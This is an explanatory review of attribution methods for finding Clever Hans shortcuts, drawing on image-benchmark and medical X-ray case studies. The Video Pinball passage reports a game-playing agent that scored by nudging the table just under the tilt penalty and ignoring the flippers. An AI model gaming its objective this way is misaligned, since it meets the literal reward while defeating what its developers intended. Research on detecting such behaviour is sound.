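# How well attribution methods detect spurious correlations and model bugs

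## Attributions, spurious correlations and what counts as detecting a bug

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. They score each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a table column) by how much it contributed to the output. Developers and auditors use the scores to check whether a model is right for the wrong reason. For example, a knee X-ray classifier might rely on the hospital's tag in the corner of the film instead of the joint.

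This failure is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to read, count and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when nobody present did, because his cue to stop was a slight, unintentional jerk of the questioner's head.

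Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. A Clever Hans predictor scores well on its test set because it uses a cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

### Basic terms

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write it as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction at an input x, relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of the features, and for images it is often a black picture. A baseline is necessary because attributing an output to a feature means comparing that output with what it would have been without the feature. For image inputs, researchers usually draw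 the scores as a picture of the same shape, called a heatmap or saliency map.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates two origins. Some links exist in the world, where waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds. Others come from data collection, such as when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. Whether a link is spurious also depends on the task. Water is irrelevant to a model that should recognise birds by their bodies but central to one that should recognise them by habitat. An attribution can therefore highlight the water, but only a person who knows the task can decide whether the water is a problem.

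A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to use. A dataset can also contain spurious correlations that the model ignores. Ordinary training rewards low error however the model achieves it, so a model tends to learn a shortcut when the spurious feature is simpler or less noisy than the relevant ones. Accuracy on a test set from the same source will not reveal the shortcut, because the correlation holds there too.

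### Three places where a bug can sit

Shortcuts are one kind of model bug. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, use that term for a defect in the training data, the model's parameters or the test input that causes wrong predictions or wrong learned associations. They sort bugs by the location of the defect:

- Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or their labels. If every bird in the training set appears against a blue sky, the model can learn to associate blue sky with "bird". Mislabelled training examples also belong here.
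- Model contamination is a defect in the parameters. A coding error might, for example, reset some of the trained weights to their starting values.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the input at the moment of prediction. The model may receive a kind of image that was absent from its training, or the deployed software may prepare images differently from the training software.

These defects would show up in attributions in different ways. If the model relies on the blue sky, the scores should fall there, which a viewer can see on a single heatmap. A mislabelled training image has no region that would reveal the error, so Adebayo and colleagues test whether the image's heatmap changes when the model trains on the wrong label instead of the right one. Detecting reset weights or unfamiliar inputs also requires comparing heatmaps with those of a model without the defect, which a developer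 may not have. This may be part of why the methods in their experiments marked a spurious background but did not conclusively identify mislabelled examples.

### The recurring methods

Eight methods appear again and again in the evidence.

- The gradient method, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to draw saliency maps, computes how fast the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly.
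- *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the same image.
- Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each average by the amount that the feature changed along the way.
- Guided backpropagation follows the gradient back through the network but discards negative signals at each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero unless its input is positive.
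- *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps a coarse grid of image positions, to draw a rough map of the regions that matter for a class.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back through the network layer by layer, dividing it up so that the scores of all the inputs add up to the output.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), blanks out random pieces of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, with most weight on the copies closest to the original.
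- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), credits each feature with the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

These methods measure somewhat different things and can disagree about the same feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the feature is responsible for the whole output, but the gradient method assigns it zero because the gradient there is zero. Integrated gradients assigns it the full 1. LIME has a different limitation on images, which it explains using patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels a photo "retro" because of its sepia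 tone.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model decides whether a photo shows a horse by computing

score = 1 · (horse evidence) + 3 · (tag present) − 2

and answers "horse" when the score is above zero. Horse evidence is a number from 0 to 3 for how much the photo's contents resemble a horse. The tag is a line of text in the corner, worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. (The example simplifies a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in real photographs.) In a linear model like this one, a natural measure of a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. The constant −2 belongs to no feature.

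| Photo | Contribution of horse evidence | Contribution of tag | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinct horse, with tag | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | horse |
| The same photo without the tag | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | not a horse |
| Clear horse, no tag | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | horse |
| Car, with tag | 0 | 3 | 1 | horse |

The attribution for the tagged photo of the indistinct horse is easy to read because the tag supplies 3 of the 3.5 positive points. Cutting out the tag lowers the score from 1.5 to −1.5, which reverses the answer. Cutting it out is an intervention check, which means adding, removing or swapping the suspected feature and measuring how the output changes. Pfungst ran one on the horse Hans. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

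In photos without a tag, the tag's contribution is 3 · 0 = 0, so the attribution doesn't show that the model depends on tags. A sound model might instead compute its score as 1 · (horse evidence) − 1. For the clear horse without a tag, both models answer "horse", and both give the horse evidence a contribution of 2.5 and the tag a contribution of 0. Even with a perfect attribution method and a thousand such photos, a reviewer would see the same heatmaps from both models.

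The zero depends on the baseline, which here is a photo without a tag. SHAP instead uses the average of the data as its baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If a fifth of the photos carry the tag, an absent tag then scores 3 · (0 − 0.2) = −0.6. In a table this could be a real clue, because the column name appears next to the score. In a photo the −0.6 would have to fall on an ordinary patch of grass or sky, and a viewer who didn't know about the tags would have little reason to guess what was missing.

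### Confirmation and discovery

Confirmation means using an attribution to check a shortcut that someone already suspects. In the example, the reviewer would collect photos that carry the tag, compute attributions for the answer "horse" and look at the corner. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recommends this approach, using inputs that contain the suspected signal and computing attributions for the class that the signal goes with.

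Discovery means finding a shortcut that nobody suspected, and it requires much more. The reviewer has to inspect a tagged photo, the method has to mark the tag, and the reviewer has to notice the mark and recognise the tag as irrelevant. The first condition can easily fail if the tag is rare. If a fifth of the photos carry the tag, a random sample of 20 will include at least one tagged photo about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). If one photo in a hundred carries it, the chance drops to about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

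Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a faithful explanation of one prediction may not describe the whole model, so they added a procedure that picks a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect. This makes better use of the reviewer's time, but the procedure can't pick a tagged photo if the collection has none. Features present in every input are easier to detect. They cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis, and argue that a reviewer would see the ID listed among the reasons for a prediction.

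Researchers disagree about how far attributions help with discovery. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, subtitled "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", appeared in 2022, the same year as the sceptical paper by Adebayo and colleagues.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

When the model relies on the tag, an attribution that marks the tag is a hit and one that does not is a miss. A miss can have two causes. The method may have failed on a tagged photo, as the gradient fails where a function goes flat, or it may have worked correctly on a photo that had no tag to mark. A better method would fix only the first kind of miss. A false alarm is an attribution that marks a feature the model does not rely on, such as a heatmap of the sound model with a bright patch over the tag.

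A method's hit rate can be very misleading on its own. If 10 of 100 models rely on the tag, and a method marks the tag in 9 of those 10 but also in 27 of the 90 that don't rely on it, the method detects 90% of the defective models, but three quarters of its alarms are false.

To count these outcomes, researchers must know what each model relies on. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) check this with an intervention. They add the signal to images that the model does not assign to the associated class, and record how often its prediction switches to that class. They count a model as dependent on the signal if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. The horse model above would switch every time, because the tag raises any score between −2 and 0 to between 1 and 3.

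They then compare the models' heatmaps in three ways. For a known signal, they measure how closely the dependent model's heatmap of a tagged image matches an ideal one that marks only the tag. For an unknown signal, they compare the two models' heatmaps of untagged images. The more alike these are, the less cause for concern a reviewer would have. For false alarms, they compare the two models' heatmaps of tagged images, where a close match means that the sound model also appears to rely on the tag.

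### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports show that an attribution can lead someone to a real shortcut, but even a long list of them gives no success rate, because researchers seldom publish the models they inspected without result. Planted signals, which are artifacts that experimenters add to the training data, provide the missing ground truth. They also ease a difficulty that Sundararajan and colleagues raise, that with an ordinary model it is hard to tell an error of the attribution method from odd behaviour of the model. However, a tag or stripe pasted at a known position, though convenient to score, may be easier to spot than artifacts that arise by accident. Experiments with people test whether a person who sees the heatmaps then makes the right decision about the model. Adebayo and colleagues called such studies the gold standard in 2020, though their own participants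 were playing the part of quality testers at an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. Field studies interview or survey practitioners to learn which methods they use and whether they follow a suspicious heatmap with an intervention check. These studies cannot establish how many bugs go undetected, because nobody knows the true number of bugs in the models concerned.

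## Case reports from image benchmarks

### The horse tag

The tagged horse photos come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images for recognising 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on it. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edge patterns in the whole image and in each of seven sub-areas, then feeds the summaries to a linear model. The second was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photos. Across the 20 classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72%, compared with 60% for the Fisher vector classifier. This score measures how well a model ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. On horses the two were nearly level, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

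The heatmaps, however, differed greatly. LRP attributed the network's scores to the horse and rider. For some photos, it attributed most of the Fisher vector classifier's scores to the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photo's source. The researchers then looked through the dataset and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse images, all from a single horse-themed website. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

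The researchers then edited photos to test the tag's effect. When they cut the tag out of a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

These edits to individual photos can't show how often the tag decides the answer. Across the test set, the classifier found a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones, but the network did not. Comparisons between groups of photos can mislead, though, because the groups may differ in other ways. Both models also seemed to depend on the hurdles in show-jumping photos. According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the network responded to the horses in mid-jump and the riders' knees. Editing the hurdles out of the photos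 would test this interpretation directly.

Finding the tag in the horse photos was a true discovery because nobody had planted it, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately used snow to bias their husky-and-wolf classifier. The discovery was fairly easy, however, because one horse photo in five carried the tag and the researchers had a second model whose heatmaps looked quite different. Researchers were still re-examining the horse example in 2026.

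The same classifier recognised boats mostly by the water around them and labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute these behaviours partly to the sub-areas, which make it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same part of the picture, and partly to a small, uniform training set.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups for a person to inspect. It works as follows:

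1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, here a grid of 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. This gives a table W in which wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 if they don't.
4. Compute the matrix L = D − W, where D lists the number of links of each heatmap along its diagonal, and sort the eigenvalues of L from smallest to largest. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap.
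5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and look at examples from each.

Suppose that a class has only four heatmaps, with a link between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two separate pairs. Adding a link between 2 and 3 changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero but is still well below the third, so the two groups remain visible. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

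For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth. The clusters corresponded to four strategies for recognising a horse:

- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in an upright photo
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a wide photo

For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the original photos, which formed only one dense group, with the tagged photos not separated from the rest. But they already knew about the tag when they ran this analysis, so it shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

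### The aeroplane padding

SpRAy also found unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for the neural network's aeroplane heatmaps, although the network's heatmaps had looked sound. One small cluster contained photos whose heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges.

The cause was a routine step in preparing the images. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space around each photo by repeating its border pixels. For a wide photo of an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain blue bands above and below. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the problem.

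To test this suspicion, they filled the space in other ways and measured the average change in the aeroplane score. On aeroplane photos, every alternative lowered the score, random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. On other photos, plain bands of a sky-like colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

This is good evidence that the network used the padding, though probably as a minor cue, since most of the positive scores for aeroplanes fell inside the annotators' bounding boxes. A test set was unlikely to expose the problem because the same software added the same bands to the test images.

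### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks trained to play Atari games. In Video Pinball, the player is supposed to keep the ball in play with the flippers at the bottom of the table. After long training, the heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. Recordings showed that the agent steered the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. It passed the ball through one target exactly four times, which earns an extra ball, and then bounced it through another target to keep collecting points.

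Whether this is a bug depends on what the agent is for. It maximised the score, as it was trained to do, but a few hard shoves would end the game on most real tables. The heatmaps are also weaker evidence here than in the horse case, because anyone can see the nudging in a recording. The researchers claim that without heatmaps, it would take many more games to learn that the agent ignores the flippers. A direct test would be to erase the flippers from the screen and see whether the agent's moves change.

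The results also depended on the attribution method. When agents playing Breakout learned to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, LRP highlighted the tunnel but gradient maps did not, so a reviewer using only gradient maps would have missed the change of strategy.

### Artifacts in ImageNet

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Reading the eigenvalues for every class would take far too long, so the paper gives each class a separability score τ, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over several ways of dividing the class into clusters. A reviewer starts with the classes that score highest.

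They tested the ranking by inspecting 103 classes: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher τ was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious artifact. In the other two groups τ was nearly useless, and some classes with very low scores also had artifacts. The researchers identified artifacts by eye, so the test concerns suspicious features in the data, not proven shortcuts.

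A high τ can also occur without a spurious correlation. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but should not be used to identify them. A person still had to distinguish the ordinary clusters from the spurious one.

They also checked several artifacts by adding each one to every validation image and measuring the accuracy of a network trained on 100 of the classes.

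| Class | Artifact | Accuracy with the artifact in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | outlines of the puzzle pieces | collapsed |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | fell clearly |
| Carton | small watermark at the bottom right | changed little |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | head of a shop mannequin | changed little |
| Garbage truck | watermark at the bottom left | changed little |

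The outlines of jigsaw puzzle pieces had the largest effect, but they are also the hardest artifact to call spurious. They are often the only difference between a picture of a puzzle and an ordinary picture, so a model that relies on them may be using a legitimate feature.

The garbage-truck result surprised Anders and colleagues, because the watermark had formed a clear cluster with high scores. The result does not prove that the cluster was a false alarm, since the watermark might raise the score for "garbage truck" without outweighing the evidence for another class, such as panda. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. Even so, a feature that looks bright on a heatmap can have very little practical effect.

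The same paper analyses biases and artifacts in Adience, a benchmark of face photos, and in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images.

### Models trained without labels

The models discussed so far learned from labels or game scores. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined models that learn without task-specific labels. Developers often build many classifiers on top of one such model, and all of them can inherit its shortcuts. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

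These models turn each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. The researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that scores pairs of patches, one from each of two images, by how much each pair adds to the similarity.

One of the models was CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. BiLRP showed that CLIP treated two photos of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then inserted the logo into every photo in a test of eight kinds of truck. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%, but that of an ordinary supervised network only from 83.8% to 83.2%. The smaller drop fits the weak effect that Anders and colleagues had found. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. The case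 is particularly well supported because the predicted failure appeared in the model whose heatmap marked the logo, and mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the suspected cause.

In photos of fish, BiLRP marked the people rather than the fish. The researchers checked this less directly, by keeping only photos with people in them and rebalancing the classes. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for a classifier built on BarlowTwins, a model that learns by matching altered copies of the same image. It also fell two points for the supervised network, so some of the drop may reflect harder photos.

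A chest X-ray example has a similar limitation. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. BiLRP showed that the model matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the text printed on them. The X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from two collections, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of those from the more varied one. Reliance on printed text would explain these errors, but so could other differences between the collections.

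The last example is a program that detects defective products by comparing each photo, pixel by pixel, with photos of defect-free ones. Its ordinary heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, with some unexplained scores on the background. The researchers discovered that these background scores came from fine-grained noise only when they divided the scores by frequency, separating fine detail from broad shapes. After they switched to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smooths such noise away, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Someone who saw only the ordinary heatmaps would have had little reason to expect this increase.

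*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of the true anomalies and found that every model it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reason. Kauffmann and colleagues later described their study as the first to show that this effect is widespread in unsupervised learning, but the 2020 paper had already shown it for defect detectors.

### Segment Attribution Tables

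SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the scores fall. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that it would split images with the same watermark into several clusters, one for each position of the watermark. This happened to a mild degree with the horse tag, which SpRAy split between portrait and landscape photos.

Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, sorts the scores by what they fall on. A second model outlines named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". The average score of a part is

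āᵢ = (sum of the scores in part i) / (number of pixels in part i).

Each image yields a table of these averages. The analyst ignores their signs, ranks the parts from most to least influential and averages the results over many images.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photos. They varied the share of watermarked zebra photos across networks. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra photos had it, but even at 25%, adding watermarks to the test photos changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The change reached 50 points in the most extreme case, where the network classified every photo with a watermark as a zebra and every other photo as a horse.

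The early accuracy figures probably understate how much the networks relied on the watermark. The extreme network scored 100% on the watermarked test set, which would be impossible if the horses in that set had watermarks too. The test therefore added the watermark only to zebras, which doesn't improve the accuracy of a network that already recognises them by their stripes. Pasting the watermark onto horses, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari, would be a more sensitive check and would also show whether the tables' signal at 15% reflects real reliance.

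The method could miss unexpected spurious features. Hinns and Martens chose twelve parts for the second model to outline, including "watermark", but an analyst who doesn't suspect a watermark might leave it off the list. Without a list, the second model selects the parts itself, so the result depends on what it can outline and name. It probably couldn't name a strip of padding or fine-grained noise.

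### The missing failures

Like other case reports, these give no success rate, because failed searches are seldom published. The manual search that missed the aeroplane padding is documented only because SpRAy later found the padding.

The cases are also less independent than their number suggests. Samek and Müller co-authored the PASCAL VOC, ImageNet and unsupervised-learning studies and helped develop LRP, the method behind nearly all of these discoveries. Other groups using other methods might report more or fewer failures.

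The horse tag, aeroplane padding and CLIP logo cases are convincing because the researchers changed the suspected feature and the output changed as expected. The case of bare upper bodies in "swimming trunks" is weaker because it rests only on a plausible interpretation of a cluster.

Anders and colleagues provide one small count of SpRAy's hits and misses. They made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, and in each they coloured a fifth of the images of one digit. They trained a network on each version and then coloured all the validation images to see whether the network had learned to rely on the colour. SpRAy gave high separability scores for the five digits where the networks most clearly depended on the colour. It missed the digit 8, where the score was close to zero although the network often classified coloured images as 8. The score for the digit 1 was high, although the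 colour affected that network's predictions comparatively little.

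## Case reports from medical imaging

Medical researchers can test a model on images from another hospital, a check that the image benchmarks lacked. A shortcut based on the first hospital's equipment or routines should stop working there, so a sharp fall in performance can reveal a problem before anyone looks at a heatmap. How much the heatmaps contributed therefore depends partly on whether the problem was already known when researchers looked at them.

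These studies usually measure performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Pneumonia and the metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a third source, a patient care network in Indiana, for external testing. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two sources.

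A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined figure is higher because a network that recognises the hospital can rank most Mount Sinai patients above most NIH patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

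Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to predict which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. To see how the network did this, they divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and mapped how strongly each cell indicated a particular hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially influential, and the maps highlighted a metal token there that technicians place in the field of view to distinguish the patient's left side from the right.

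Many other cells also pointed to NIH, so the token stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average score from each map. The network could therefore have recognised the hospital from the rest of the image even with the token covered, but someone who saw only the adjusted maps might conclude that covering it would solve the problem.

These maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, so they show which cues were available to the pneumonia network but not which ones it used. The evidence that it used information about the hospital comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

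| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the pattern fits a network that uses the hospital as a shortcut. The gap almost disappeared when the hospital carried no information about the disease.

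The researchers made another discovery without using heatmaps. A network could tell X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the X-rays themselves.

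### COVID-19 from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays. These groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any systematic difference between the sources also separated positive from negative. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe this as nearly the worst possible case of confounding. They built networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned.

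They used two datasets:

- Dataset I followed the common practice. Its positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and its negative images from the 112,120 X-rays of the NIH collection.
- Dataset II was meant to be cleaner, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. However, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over a different period.

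Networks trained on dataset I did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on dataset II. Networks trained on dataset II also did poorly on dataset I, although the researchers had expected dataset II's more similar sources to leave less room for shortcuts. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the team audited hundreds of models and looked for specific shortcuts after seeing the drops.

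Before attributing the gap to shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since X-rays in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than X-rays of everyone with a positive test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

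They made the heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were COVID-negative training images, so the scores explain how a network's output for an X-ray differs from its average output for negative ones. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the networks had learned some real signs of disease. Many also highlighted laterality markers (the letters or tokens that show left and right), whose style differed between the sources, and arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the online collection.

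Other bright areas were harder to interpret, because a heatmap shows where a cue is but not which property of that area matters. These areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers thought they were highlighted because the sources differed in how patients were positioned and whether the beam entered from the front or the back.

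### Generated images and swapped markers

DeGrave and colleagues next used generative networks to look for differences between positive and negative images. One network learned to alter a negative X-ray until another network could not distinguish it from real positive ones, and a third learned the reverse alteration. The training also penalised alterations that the opposite network could not undo, which helps preserve the rest of the image.

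The alterations agreed with the heatmaps. The generative networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as real disease would, but they also added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the image borders. The networks learned from the images and not from the COVID-19 classifiers, so their alterations are fairly independent evidence of how the image sources differ. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, which links the alterations to the classifiers' decisions. This does not isolate the effect of any one alteration, because the lungs, markers and borders could all change at once.

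Swapping the markers was a more specific intervention check. The researchers exchanged the laterality markers of one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The p-value was

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that moved the output further than the marker did.

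| Image | Change in log odds | Equivalent change in the odds | p | Random swaps with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, given the negative image's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0.001 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative, given the positive image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 0.005 | 4 of 1,000 |

The output moved in opposite directions in the two images. This is expected if the marker's style matters, but there is no reason to expect it if the networks only reacted to a disturbed image. But the figures come from a single pair of X-rays, so they can't show how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

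The heatmaps most clearly helped the researchers discover a shoulder cue. They highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in positive X-rays, where these tended to lie at the upper edge of the image, but not in negative ones, where they lay slightly lower. The researchers therefore suspected that the network used shoulders in the upper corners as evidence of COVID-19. When they moved the shoulder region of a negative X-ray to the upper corner, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700.

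### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

A classifier that performs well at another hospital may still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and found that they also worked well at new hospitals. So if more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training and the external data, a classifier can gain accuracy on both by recognising men. The difference in patients' positions also occurred in both of their datasets.

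They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Half of the performance had disappeared at the new hospitals, and part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that still worked there. How large a part is uncertain, because a network's ability to recognise sex doesn't prove that the COVID-19 classifiers used sex.

Zech and colleagues give a simpler example. Doctors treat pneumothorax, or air around the lung, by inserting a chest tube, so the tube often appears in X-rays labelled with the condition. A network that detected tubes could do well at every hospital where doctors use them. But in an emergency department it might miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, because they have not yet been treated.

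DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their shoulder result is good evidence that heatmaps can find cues that external testing might miss. It does not establish that heatmaps would find all such cues, and in their study external testing first revealed the problem.

### The 2024 COVID-19 benchmark

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, tested whether better data would help. They retrained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from a national UK collection. They then tested the models on held-out images from the collection, X-rays from Leeds (which had supplied no training images), and X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

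Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. The best model in the benchmark, XCEPTION NET, reached 0.75 on the national collection, 0.78 in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada. With the same decision threshold, it detected 65% of the COVID-19 cases in Leeds but only 30% in Granada.

This fall in performance is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because even a sound model could perform worse when the labels and the severity of the disease change. In the UK data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before and 28 days after it, whereas in the Spanish data the test had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. The Granada set also included 76 positive X-rays in which radiologists saw no sign of COVID-19, and the model missed 99% of them.

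Heatmaps of XCEPTION NET's correct COVID-19 predictions differed by method. Grad-CAM mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Gradient backpropagation, whose heatmaps are finer, also marked heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Harkness and colleagues describe these only as possible shortcuts, and they did not erase or swap the objects to test whether the model relied on them.

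They had more evidence about the direction of the beam. Technicians take the X-ray from the front when patients are too ill to get into the standard position. These X-rays made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones. The model also gave more false positives for X-rays taken from the front. This fits the bright heart edges in the heatmaps, since the heart's outline varies greatly with the direction of the beam. However, patients too ill for the standard position may also have other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19.

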